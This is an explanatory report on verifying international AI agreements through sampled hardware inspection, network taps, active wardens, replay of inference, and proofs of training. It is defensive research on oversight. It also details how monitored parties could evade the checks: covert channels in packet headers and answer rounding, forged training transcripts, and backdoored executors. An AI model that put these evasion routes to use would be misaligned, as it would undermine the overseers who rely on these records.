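Kütt and Glaser did not test their device on a warhead. They also had not yet found a way to confirm that its 6502 chip was genuine, and a modern factory could hide a far more powerful processor inside an old-looking package. They planned to look for ways to check this, either by comparing the chip with the known circuit under a high-resolution X-ray microscope or by proving its age. There may be as many as ten billion 6502s in existence, so each side could buy its own from randomly chosen second-hand dealers,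 and a saboteur would not know which ones to alter.

### Comparing two objects without recording either

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 that the equipment should never acquire the secret. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The three designed a physical version for warheads, and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested its main elements in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

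The inspector wants to know whether an object is identical to a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a row of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so it needs no electronics. Fewer bubbles form behind denser material, so the pattern is a rough picture of the object's interior.

To hide that picture, the host preloads each detector with the bubbles that the object will prevent from forming. Suppose an unobstructed detector would form 1,200 bubbles. An inch of steel stops 44% of the neutrons, so a detector behind it would gain 672 bubbles, and the host preloads it with the missing 528. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, which the inspector could have predicted without any measurement. If someone has replaced the steel with aluminium, which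 stops only 27%, the detector will show about 1,404. Chance accounts for only about 35 bubbles either way, so the inspector can detect the substitution.

An inspector would also learn nothing about the object from the random scatter in the numbers. The preload and the measurement each vary by chance in a way that depends on their size, but their sum varies exactly as a single exposure of 1,200 would.

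The host could cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, it must prepare a set for every object, including the reference warhead, before the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Philippe and colleagues take ten objects, one of them the genuine reference, and a test that misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The cheater's best plan is to present nine fakes and nine sets to match. With probability 1/10 the one honest set lands on the genuine warhead and nothing looks wrong. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses one time in ten. The total chance of escape is

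0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Three independent rounds reduce it to 0.7%. A cheater also risks revealing its own secrets, because the bubble counts are no longer flat and start to show how the real weapon differs from the fake.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. The matching arrangement gave a flat result. The equipment easily detected three altered arrangements: one reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence was weaker when an aluminium cube replaced one of the steel cubes. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so the parties would want to repeat the test.

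The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The method also depends on a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, and on guards to prevent anyone from swapping it. The test distinguished two-inch cubes, so it is no use for comparing circuits with features thousands of times thinner than a hair. But the method's two main ideas also apply to monitoring AI chips. A tap that hashes passing traffic without storing it would reveal fewer secrets if the Verifier later examined it. And the party that prepares the equipment should not know how the other will use each piece.

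### From the drawing board to the data centre

No one has carried out the whole procedure for AI monitoring devices, but the nuclear programmes suggest how it might go:

1. Engineers from both sides write one specification. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that it cover the data, the analysis, the hardware, the software and the limits that safety and security rules will impose on site. The parties then commit to the design files.
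2. They order parts from several suppliers in different countries, so that one dishonest factory cannot compromise every device. Where an ordinary part will do, they buy it from general stock without telling the seller what it is for.
3. From the moment the finished devices leave the factory, neither side is ever alone with them. They go into a store with a lock and a guard from each side, and each side adds seals with its own random marks.
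4. Shortly before installation, the parties draw lots with a number to which both have contributed. Some devices go to the Verifier's laboratory, some to the Prover's, and the rest to the data centre.
5. The laboratories take their devices apart. They read out the firmware, X-ray the circuit boards, and photograph the chips layer by layer for comparison with the design. None of these devices ever returns to the store.
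6. Engineers install the others while both sides watch, then seal the enclosures. Spares stay under guard, and a replacement goes through the same lottery.
7. When a device comes out of service, both sides watch as someone destroys the parts that could hold secrets. The Verifier may take the rest.

The fourth step largely resolves the conflict between authentication and certification. Each laboratory can use whatever destructive tests it likes, and the Prover has no reason to withhold the devices because they have never handled secret information. Each side examines its own sample, so neither has to trust the other's findings.

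Seals are probably the weakest part of the list. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom thought theirs might be adequate for a short time, but over a longer period the host could use a whole state's resources to defeat them. Because a data centre runs for years, the parties would need to test the seals on the actual surfaces first, replace them regularly, and keep cameras or guards on the devices.

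### How many devices to take apart

The earlier sampling formula slightly overstates the number here, because it treats every draw as independent. Each device that goes to a laboratory leaves fewer in the store, so later draws are more likely to find an altered one. For a delivery of N devices, of which K are altered, the chance that n random devices include none of the K is

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

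With 1,000 devices, the results are as follows.

| Altered devices | Number to dismantle for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one by dismantling 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 6% |
| 2 | 777 | 12% |
| 5 | 450 | 27% |
| 10 | 258 | 46% |
| 50 | 57 | 96% |
| 100 | 29 | 99.9% |

The assurance this check gives depends on the cheater's goal. If the parties dismantle 60 taps and install 940, each installed tap monitors about 213 of the fleet's 200,000 chips. A Prover that wants to hide a training run on 10,000 chips must alter at least 47 taps, and there is about a 95% chance that at least one of those is among the 60 dismantled. The Verifier can therefore get good assurance by dismantling 6% of the delivery.

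The Prover is in a worse position because, as Aarne and Petrie noted, a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model. If one tap in 1,000 had been altered, dismantling 60 would give a 6% chance of finding it. That would deter a covert adversary only if its loss from being exposed were about 17 times the value of the secret. To raise the chance to 95%, the parties would have to destroy 950 taps to install 50. The Prover should instead ensure that a single altered tap cannot send anything out.

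If a laboratory recognises only half of the altered devices it examines, the parties need to dismantle about 520 devices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten altered ones.

### Changes that a laboratory may not see

Examiners can usually find an extra chip on a circuit board, and they can find extra wires and transistors on a simple chip. Modern chips are much harder to check. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip layout with its original logic design as a problem that still needs research.

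A factory can also sabotage a chip without changing its layout, as in the doping attack that Cankaya cited. Measuring the chip's timing, its power use and the random numbers it generates may reveal such sabotage, but a careful saboteur will have tried the same measurements first.

If the laboratory can't detect a change, dismantling more devices won't help, so the parties have to use several factories and choose parts too simple to hide much in.

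Old processors are easier to inspect than modern ones, which makes them useful for small tasks. The 6502's features are about 8 thousandths of a millimetre across, large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Such a chip could compare two hashes, count the faults allowed in a year or turn on a red or green light. It is too slow to record the traffic on a fast data-centre link, which carries 400 billion bits, or 50 billion bytes, a second. A 6502 running at 1 MHz executes at most 500,000 instructions a second, so about 100,000 bytes would pass during each instruction.

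Analogue parts such as optical splitters can handle the speed. An optical splitter is a piece of glass that divides the light in one fibre between two other fibres. It has no memory, program or power supply, and either side can cut open as many as it likes. A saboteur could still disguise electronics as a splitter, but the fake would need a power source, which an X-ray would probably show. But the splitter only copies the light. A tap also needs a fast receiver and a modern chip to turn that light into bits and then into hashes, and neither side can fully check those parts.

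## Recording activity with devices that each side trusts separately

Both sides can cut open an optical splitter, but neither can fully check the receiver and chip that turn its light into hashes. The design in Cankaya's overview allows for this. The Verifier makes the tap at home, and only the Verifier has to trust that it hashes the traffic correctly. The Prover can still suspect the tap of spying, because the Prover receives a copy of every bit the tap sends out and can work out what those bits should have been.

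The Prover can check the tap's output because the traffic is its own. The same data always gives the same hash, so the tap has only one correct output. If the tap alters even one bit to pass on a secret, its output will differ from the Prover's own calculation. The Verifier doesn't need to trust any of the Prover's computers, because it built the device that produces the hashes. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical components that control where the light goes.

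### Following one request

Suppose a customer asks the fleet of 200,000 chips to summarise a contract. In the earlier example the parties installed 940 taps, each on the link that connects about 213 chips to everything else. In Cankaya's design, the request then leaves a record in five steps:

1. The request arrives over one of those links. The answer leaves over the same link one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The link also carries other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands.
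2. The tap receives all of this as packets, the small units in which a network carries data. It hashes a fixed number of packets together, then starts on the next batch. Nobody can reprogram its circuits, which read only the packets' addressing information. Nothing singles out the request about the contract.
3. The hashes leave on a separate fibre, where a splitter sends one copy to the Verifier and one to the Prover. The tap does not add the time, because a dishonest tap could hide a message in the last digits. Instead, each side notes when a hash arrives.
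4. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results.
5. The Prover keeps the traffic on its own site, along with a manifest that lists what each run of hashes covers.

In the manifest, the Prover might write that hashes 5,000 to 5,040 cover the answer to request 812. The Prover would gain little from a false entry, because a check of the record would expose it. Without the manifest, the Verifier could not tell where one answer ends and the next begins, and would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete one. The Prover can keep the detailed manifest to itself and give the Verifier a vaguer one, with labels such as "answer" or "file download". Even this version shows how busy each link was, so the parties should treat it as a disclosure and agree on it in advance.

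If the Verifier later challenges a hash, the Prover puts the matching traffic into an evaluation environment on the same site.

### One hash a minute

The sample disclosure allowed each tap to send one hash a minute. About 320,000 tokens a second could come from 213 chips, based on figures in Cankaya's study of network taps. If each token travels in its own packet and each hash covers 150 packets, one tap computes about 128,000 hashes a minute.

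The tap can combine these hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one is left after 17 rounds. A change to any packet would change that final hash. To prove later that a batch of 150 packets belonged to that minute, the Prover needs only the packets and 17 other hashes, one from each round. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Cankaya suggests a variant of it to stop the Prover from secretly dropping hashes on their way to the Verifier. All 940 taps together would send about 16 gigabytes of hashes a year, which would fit on a memory stick.

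Larger batches also make it harder to guess the data behind each hash. A model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 options. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* warns that if each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and use them to read the model's answers. When each hash covers 100 packets, there are far too many possibilities to try.

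A link that carries no traffic for a minute always produces the same hash, so the Verifier could tell that it was idle. The Prover could prevent this by sending a fresh random number into the data centre over each link every minute.

### Splitters, one-way links and filters

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya recommends splitters that technicians can swap while the link is running, so that either side can pick one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

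The Verifier also has to send data in, such as the list of hashes it wants to challenge, and the cable it uses could also leak secrets out. A one-way link, or data diode, prevents this. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The Prover puts splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for light travelling the wrong way, which should never appear.

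Comparing bits is not enough to check the outgoing hashes, because a tap could send the correct hash while hiding a message in the exact colour, brightness or timing of the light. To block any such message, the Prover puts its own repeater in the line. The repeater turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the bits, and sends only those bits onwards with its own laser, at times the Prover controls.

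The Verifier now has to worry that the repeater changed the hashes, so a splitter after the repeater sends a copy of its output back to the tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. If the tap also signs each hash, using a method that allows only one valid signature per message, the Verifier's officials at home can detect changes too.

| Part | Who relies on it | What the other side fears | How the other side checks |
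|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Electronics disguised as glass | Either side can take one away and cut it open |
| Tap | The Verifier, for correct hashes | Secrets hidden in the output | The Prover recomputes every hash |
| Repeater | The Prover, to remove hidden signals | Altered or missing hashes | The tap compares a copy, and the Verifier expects a hash every minute |
| Store of traffic | The Prover, to keep its data private | Altered or missing records | An altered record won't match its hash, and a missing one counts as a failure |

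A Prover could not cheat by simply switching off a tap, because the Verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. It would have to make the tap send hashes of innocent traffic that never crossed the link, and keep records that matched those hashes. A Verifier that wanted to spy would have to get data past the repeater and the Prover's comparison, send it out of the building by a route that avoids the monitored fibres, or recruit an inspector or guard.

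### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing does not cover everything that crosses a link. Each packet begins with a header, which contains addresses and several numbers that the sender can choose freely. A dishonest Prover could use those numbers to encode the results of a secret computation. Checking the records later would not expose this, because any value is legitimate for those numbers and operators don't usually keep headers.

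In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (2026), Cankaya and four colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that combines a tap with an "active warden", a machine that rewrites the parts of passing traffic whose content isn't fixed. They place it just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic inside is also encrypted, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover stores the keys for later checks.

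The warden replaces each free number in a header with a random one. The numbers are random because outsiders could predict simpler, fixed ones and hijack customers' connections. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the warden combines a number from each side, as the parties do when they choose which records to check. It prepares a list of these combined numbers in advance so that packets aren't delayed. Both sides can use splitters to check that the warden used the next number on the list. The warden also keeps a table of the numbers it replaced so that each answer reaches the right customer.

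The device holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because a model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. The team had only simulated it in Python, at about 39 million bits a second. The paper's worst case is a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 320 billion bits a second, about 8,000 times as much. That gap is probably less serious than it looks, because engineers have built the main parts separately. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a warden that can handle links of 100 billion bits a second. Hashing 410 billion bits a second would take about 13% of the circuitry on a reprogrammable chip that costs about $4,000. But existing wardens only need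 the trust of one party, and combining these parts for two rivals is new and untested. According to the paper, a demonstration would probably cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What recording would cost

The paper estimates that the Prover in its 100,000-chip example would have to store 1,260 million gigabytes of outgoing traffic a year. That would take about 45,000 hard disks and cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Both figures double for the example fleet. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that every token leaves in a wrapper of about 200 characters. The Prover could regenerate most of the wrapper instead of storing it, but would need special networking software to do so, because ordinary operating systems divide the same answer into packets differently each time.

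The taps are cheaper. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips sends out about 600 billion bits a second when serving customers, which is close to the paper's figure after doubling. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, the parts for taps at the edge of the site would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of a $9.3 billion data centre. The example fleet instead has 940 taps on smaller links. At the same prices, with one chip and two optical transceivers each, they would cost about $5.5 million, or 0.06%.

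These figures cover only parts, not installation, guards or spare equipment. Spares matter because traffic has to pass through an active warden, so if the warden fails, the chips behind it are cut off. Cankaya estimates the revenue of a group of 256 chips at about $100,000 a day.

### What the gateway device leaves out

The device records what enters and leaves, so it can expose the results of a secret computation when they are sent out, but it cannot show what the chips are doing before then. The paper leaves guarding the building and checking the records to others. The device also does nothing to stop hidden messages from coming in, since a customer's request can contain any text.

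The Prover could leak the most data through the answers themselves. Rerunning the same request can produce a slightly different answer because of tiny differences in rounding, so a checker has to tolerate small discrepancies. The Prover could choose among the tolerated answers to send a message. The paper estimates that this would carry about 0.1 bits per token. For a fleet of 200,000 chips at full load, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a very large model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures in the middle of answers would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

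More exact replay would shrink this gap. Cankaya separately estimates about 100 bits a second for a well-controlled link, which is 400,000 times less. Cankaya calls testing this estimate against real traffic the most important open question about relying on outside links alone.

A related design accepts that some output will remain unexplained and tries to measure how much. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the Verifier's equipment commits to the encrypted traffic, and the Prover must later show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. In information theory, a token that the computation gave a probability p contains

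−log₂ p

bits of unexplained information. At a probability of 99% this is about 0.014 bits, and at 50% it is a full bit. The parties could then agree on a limit, which is easier to defend than a claim that nothing leaks. At the time of that paper, a prototype was only planned.

Some outgoing data, such as temperature readings and error logs, is unrelated to answers. Nobody can recompute a temperature, so the rules have to limit how many readings may leave and how precise they can be.

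### Why training is harder to record

A group of 256 chips serving customers can hold a complete copy of the model, so the heavy traffic between its chips stays inside the group. The group sends out less than a billion bits a second, which a cheap network card can handle.

In a large training run, many groups work on one model and repeatedly send each other corrections to its weights. If the model has 70 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes. Training software normally completes this exchange in seconds, but it would take 24 minutes over a link that carries 0.77 billion bits a second, the rate Cankaya calculates for a group serving customers.

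This difference helps the Verifier because groups of 213 chips cannot easily train a large model together if each group has only one slow, monitored link. One group working alone at the speed assumed earlier would need about 37 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. To run the secret job on 10,000 chips, a Prover would have to connect 47 groups, either through their taps or with cables that inspectors could find. Some training methods can work with much less communication, with some loss of quality, so slow links make secret training harder but do not rule it out.

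Isolating the groups would also disrupt a common setup in which one group processes requests and another generates the answers, with heavy traffic between them. Operators would have to do both jobs within each group or put two groups behind one tap.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a lighter method that measures only the amount and rate of traffic, which reveals less to the Verifier. These measurements may be enough to distinguish serving customers from large-scale training, but they cannot show which model produced an answer.

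Declared training runs need fast links. The parties can draw the boundary around the whole training cluster and tap only its outer links, but that leaves everything inside unrecorded. Cankaya notes that some of Google's groups contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire leading training run could finish without any data passing through a tap between groups.

The alternative is to tap the internal links. The following table gives Cankaya's estimates, which are calculations and not measurements.

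| Where the taps go | What they record | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Everything | About 0.01% |
| Links between chips and storage | Probably everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Random samples | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level |
| Copper links inside racks | Nothing without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

The storage links are the best place to start, because they show when a run reads its data and saves its model. The links between chips carry too much traffic to store in full, and a hash can't be checked once the data behind it is gone. The taps might therefore have to store the sampled data themselves, which would give the Prover a new reason to worry about what the taps contain. Splitters also don't work on copper wires, which manufacturers are using to connect more and more chips within a rack.

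A first agreement could therefore separate serving customers from declared training. Chips that serve customers would sit in small groups behind recorded links. Declared training would take place in a few named clusters, where inspectors could check cables and storage more closely.

### No link that nobody monitors

This recording scheme fails if data can leave the building by a route the devices don't monitor. The most obvious route is an extra cable, but a determined state could also try sending data by radio or as electrical signals in the wiring. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that nobody can close every route, but that the Verifier can make them too slow to matter. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

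MIRI expects that shielding, sensors and inspections could achieve this in a guarded building, with parts costing less than 1% of the price of the chips. This expectation is based on a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has shown that the combination works in a real data centre.

The tolerance also suits some rules better than others. If the agreement forbids using AI to design a weapon, the AI's answer could be only a few pages of text, perhaps 10,000 characters. That would take 16 seconds to leave at the same rate, so the Verifier must also account for what the chips were doing.

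Cankaya suggests an optional second record. The Verifier's equipment fills a machine's spare memory with random data, then requests random parts of it within a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. If the machine returns the correct data on time, its memory has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, during which the chips would generate no revenue.

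### Guards, cameras and inspectors

In addition to seals, Cankaya requires guards or cameras to continuously monitor who enters, which equipment they touch, the tap cables and the site's outer boundary. The Verifier's sensors may send an alarm but nothing else. Inspectors examine optical parts, seals and devices at random. MIRI adds unannounced inspections, possibly by teams from several organisations whose members watch each other.

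The guards are also a risk to the Prover, since a foreign guard who stands next to the machines every night may be able to learn more than any tap could. Mixed teams make it harder to recruit a guard unnoticed, but they also bring more foreigners into the building. Keeping a guard from each side at one post around the clock takes about ten people, so the parties should group the taps in a few rooms where the cabling allows it. Some Provers will still refuse to admit foreign guards to a site that does military work. Cankaya's design would also allow cameras and sensors to do the monitoring, but it leaves open how to securely install the taps and their power supply.

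### Devices that do not share a flaw

The cross-checks work only if the two sides' devices do not share the same flaw. Suppose each device has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a spy could use. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 0.01%. If both sides bought the same chip or copied the same code, that chance could be as high as 1%.

Published designs make it harder to keep the two sides' devices independent, because it is easiest for both sides to build the same design. The two sides should share a specification, since their hashes have to match, but each should write its own code and make or buy its own chips. Cankaya also proposes putting several processors from different suppliers inside each tap and comparing their results.

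Teams that work separately still tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, mostly where the problem was difficult. The parties should therefore give the taps a very simple task, and test awkward cases, such as damaged or unusually short packets, on both sides' devices together.

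Cankaya does not settle how a tap should report that its processors disagree. The alarm signal would have to leave the building, and a compromised tap could use the same channel to send out other information.

### From stock exchanges to AI racks

Similar recording equipment already works in places where people have reasons to cheat. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and time the traffic on its trading network. A German company makes a network card with a reprogrammable chip for classified NATO networks. In both cases, however, one organisation is in charge and everyone else has to accept its equipment.

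Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo says another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

A pilot of this kind could also measure what traffic crosses the edge of a working data centre. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that all outgoing traffic is at most 100 times the traffic to customers, and the design assumes that the Prover can explain almost all of it. File transfers, maintenance sessions and software updates may be harder to explain than answers sent to customers. If such transfers, sessions and updates make up much of the traffic, operators will have to change how they run their sites before the taps' records are of much use.

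## Examining confidential records without handing them over

The taps give the Verifier hashes of the traffic, and the Prover keeps the traffic itself. Suppose the weekly draw picks a hash that covers the customer's request to summarise a contract. The Prover then has to show that an approved model produced the summary, while keeping the contract, the summary and the model's weights in its own building.

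Cankaya's overview does this in an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. A challenge goes through six steps:

1. The Verifier sends the hash in over a one-way link.
2. The Prover supplies the matching traffic, its manifest entry and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. The computers reassemble the packets into a request and an answer, and check them against the hash and the manifest.
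4. They run the declared model on the request again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. They check whether the agreement allowed the computation.
6. They compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. Both sides get a copy.

Missing or altered traffic counts as a failure. If the rerun gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied about the work, logged a setting wrongly or had a technical fault. If the computers' outputs don't match, no result leaves the environment and the two sides have to investigate.

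The environment needs much tighter isolation than the data centre around it, because it contains programmable computers that the Verifier controls and that read the Prover's secrets. Cankaya thinks it could fit in three server racks, which guards can watch far more closely than a whole building. The Prover could put an environment in each data centre, so that records never leave the site, or share one among several data centres, so that records could leak from fewer places. A shared environment would require a secure way to move the records between buildings.

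The fourth step is the hardest technically. Researchers have proposed doing it on computers that both sides trust, on computers that each side trusts separately, or with a mathematical proof.

### A cluster that both sides trust

Shavit's design uses a "trusted cluster" to check training runs. Its chips have no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so they keep nothing after the check. A third party could maintain the cluster, or both sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests building one for each type of AI chip to avoid compatibility problems.

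Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the cluster repeats only short segments of the Prover's training transcript. Each segment lies between two of the transcript's intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The procedure comes from proof of learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model:

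1. Check that the starting weights look random.
2. Choose several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, that are k training steps apart.
3. Start from Wᵢ and repeat the k steps with the recorded data, which gives a new set of weights, W′.
4. Accept the segment if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′‖ < ε.

The left side of the last line is the distance between the recorded weights and the repeated ones. The tolerance, ε, allows for rounding noise.

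In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to forge such a transcript. An honest developer produces the checkpoints by training on the data, but a forger invents the checkpoints first, then makes small changes to the data until training on it seems to lead from each checkpoint to the next. Every segment then passes, and the forgery takes much less computation than the training did. Congyu Fang and colleagues argued the same year that the problem extends beyond one faulty procedure. Training is noisy and nobody has a precise model of the noise, so a checker can't be sure of accepting every honest transcript while rejecting every false one.

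Proof of learning was meant to stop a thief who had only the finished model and the unordered data. A Prover in an international agreement has the true transcript, and may be willing to spend twice the cost of training to disguise a forbidden run. The agreement therefore needs a stronger method, which Shavit calls proof of training transcript but left to future work to find. An honest transcript must pass with high probability in a reasonable checking time, and there must be no quick way to make a substantially different transcript that also passes.

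Some forgeries are easy to block. A Prover could claim that the weights logged by a chip were only random starting values, or present one long run as many short ones, each starting with the previous run's final weights. Requiring every run to start with weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed prevents both, because the cluster can regenerate those weights and compare.

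The spacing of the checkpoints also affects how much data the Prover must store and how long the reruns take. For example, a declared run of 10²⁶ operations might have 10,000 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each. If the Prover forged 5% of the segments, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including a forged one. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, could repeat those 59 segments in about 17 days. With only 1,000 checkpoints, the Prover would have to store 10,000 terabytes instead of 100,000, but the reruns would take nearly six months. In both cases, the cluster must be able to recognise a forged segment when it repeats one, and its ability to do so remains unproven.

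The chips are an even bigger obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Cankaya's overview avoids it altogether.

### Replay on each side's own computers

Cankaya replaces the trusted cluster with at least three small ones, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. They have different suppliers and software, and each sits in its own isolated enclosure. Optical splitters give all three the same input. Before a result leaves, the system compares the three outputs bit by bit. As with the taps, a secret added to the Verifier's output would cause a mismatch. If the Prover's cluster gives a false result for the replay, the Verifier still has its own cluster's result.

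This arrangement lets either side block a result. The Prover's cluster could return "pass" whenever the other two return "fail", and no result would be released. But every blocked result leads to an investigation, and a Prover whose cluster keeps disagreeing with the other two will have trouble explaining this as chance.

A state may not fully trust its own cluster either, because replaying a large model in a reasonable time takes fast AI chips, which few countries can make. Cankaya therefore splits the work between a small trusted device, the instructor, and a fast untrusted one, the executor. The instructor is simple enough for engineers to prove its logic correct, while the executor can be an ordinary AI server.

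For the contract request, the instructor holds both the request and the recorded summary, but sends the executor only the model and the request. The executor runs the model and returns its result, which the instructor compares with the recorded summary. A tampered executor can't just copy the summary, because it never receives it.

Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic design in which a simple "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before letting any output through. The prototype sentry has 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make a formal proof practical.

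Withholding the answer helps only if the executor can't get it some other way. Suppose the Prover's country made the executor's chips and built in a secret function that checks each request for a hidden message. An accomplice posing as a customer could then hide the false answer in a request, and the executor would return that answer. The Verifier should therefore choose executors whose makers are unlikely to be working with the Prover. The third party's cluster also gives some protection if it uses different chips.

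### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Comparing outputs bit by bit works only if honest computers produce the same bits. AI chips often appear to produce different ones, because they round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

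A model's sums have thousands of terms, and a chip divides each sum among many circuits. How the software divides a sum depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes a different word, when the chip is busy than when it is quiet. A Prover could use these differences to smuggle messages past the gateway device.

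Most of the variation turns out to be predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of models on Nvidia chips with standard software and got identical bits every time, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the software divides the work among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size

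Different chips of the same model produced the same results. The results depended on the number of other requests in a batch, but not on their content. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in whatever order the circuits finish. Cankaya found these exceptions only in some AI models with heavily compressed weights, and one of those models gave repeatable results once it used a different routine.

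While a model is serving customers, only the batch size changes from one step to the next, so the Prover needs to log just one extra number per step. The checker doesn't need the same chips as the Prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates all the rounding done by several Nvidia chips. In one test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it correctly predicted all 71 million values that Cankaya compared.

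Imitating a chip in software is slow, but only a small sample of requests has to be checked. On Cankaya's figures, checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each within a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic alone and at least 30 once the slowdown from imitation is included. For ten times as many requests of 100,000 tokens each, the same reasoning gives about 2,750 processors.

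Rounding errors can also help show that the Prover secretly added its own requests to a batch, because the larger batch would often produce different errors in the customers' answers. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the errors from processing a prompt once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens, although it still affected the errors from generating the answer.

Developers can also use software that gives the same result at any batch size. Cankaya reports that one such effort, by Thinking Machines Lab, reduced the chips' output by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal losses for its V4 model. *EigenAI* (2026) goes further and describes a service that fixes the type of chip, the software and every relevant setting before a request runs, accepts the answer by default, and reruns the request if somebody disputes the answer. Making results independent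 of batch size simplifies replay, but the verifier can then no longer use rounding errors to check whether the batch contained hidden requests. An agreement might therefore require software whose results vary with batch size.

Cankaya tested exact replay only on Nvidia chips and only for inference. Training involves more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. But nobody has yet shown the same bit-for-bit imitation for a large training run.

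### Proof without a rerun

With a zero-knowledge proof, no computer that the Verifier controls would have to touch the confidential records. The Prover would make the proof on its own chips and send it to the Verifier, who could check it at home. In general terms, the proof shows that the Prover knows some private data w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is a public computation and x and y are public values. For the contract request, the Prover would put the contract, the summary and the weights in w, and make public only the hashes that it has already handed over.

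Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, where C now stands for the product, the Verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

with semicolons between the rows. If r is (2, 3), both sides come to (104, 236). If the Prover had changed the 22 to 23, the right side would begin with 107. Multiplying two matrices of 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications, while this test takes 75 million. Proof systems for AI apply related tricks to numbers that the Prover has committed to but not revealed. Making the proof is still far more work than running the model.

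The figures most often used come from zkLLM, a system published in 2024 that hides a model's weights. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya applies this speed to the fleet of 200,000 chips. One chip makes about 108 proofs a day, so 100 chips (0.05% of the fleet) make about 11,000. If all of them pass, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

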